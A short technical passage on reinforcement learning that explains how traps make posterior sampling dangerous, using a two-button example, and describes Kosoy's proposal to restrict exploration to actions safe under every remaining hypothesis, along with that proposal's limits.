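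Traps make posterior sampling dangerous. Suppose the left button always gives a reward of 0.5. The agent assigns 1% probability to the hypothesis that pressing the right button leads to a reward of 1 at every step, and 99% to the hypothesis that it ends all reward. Pressing left provides no evidence about the right button. The Bayes-optimal policy is to press left forever, because the expected reward per step is 0.5, compared with 0.01 for pressing right. But posterior sampling draws the optimistic hypothesis with 1% probability each time, and then presses right. The probability that the agent has pressed right is 63% after 100 draws and approaches 100% as the draws continue.

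Kosoy has suggested restricting the agent's actions to prevent this. Each hypothesis comes with a list of actions that are safe in each state if that hypothesis is true. The agent explores using only actions that are safe under every hypothesis it still considers possible. As it learns, it may rule out some hypotheses, which can make more actions available. In the button example, the agent would never press right.

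This restriction excludes policies because of the harm they might do, regardless of how much computation they need. It can leave the agent without any permitted action, or unable to learn enough to find the best policy. Kosoy argues that a designer can efficiently check whether this will happen for a list of small hypotheses with such labels. Without the labels, even deciding whether a prior with traps is learnable is NP-hard.
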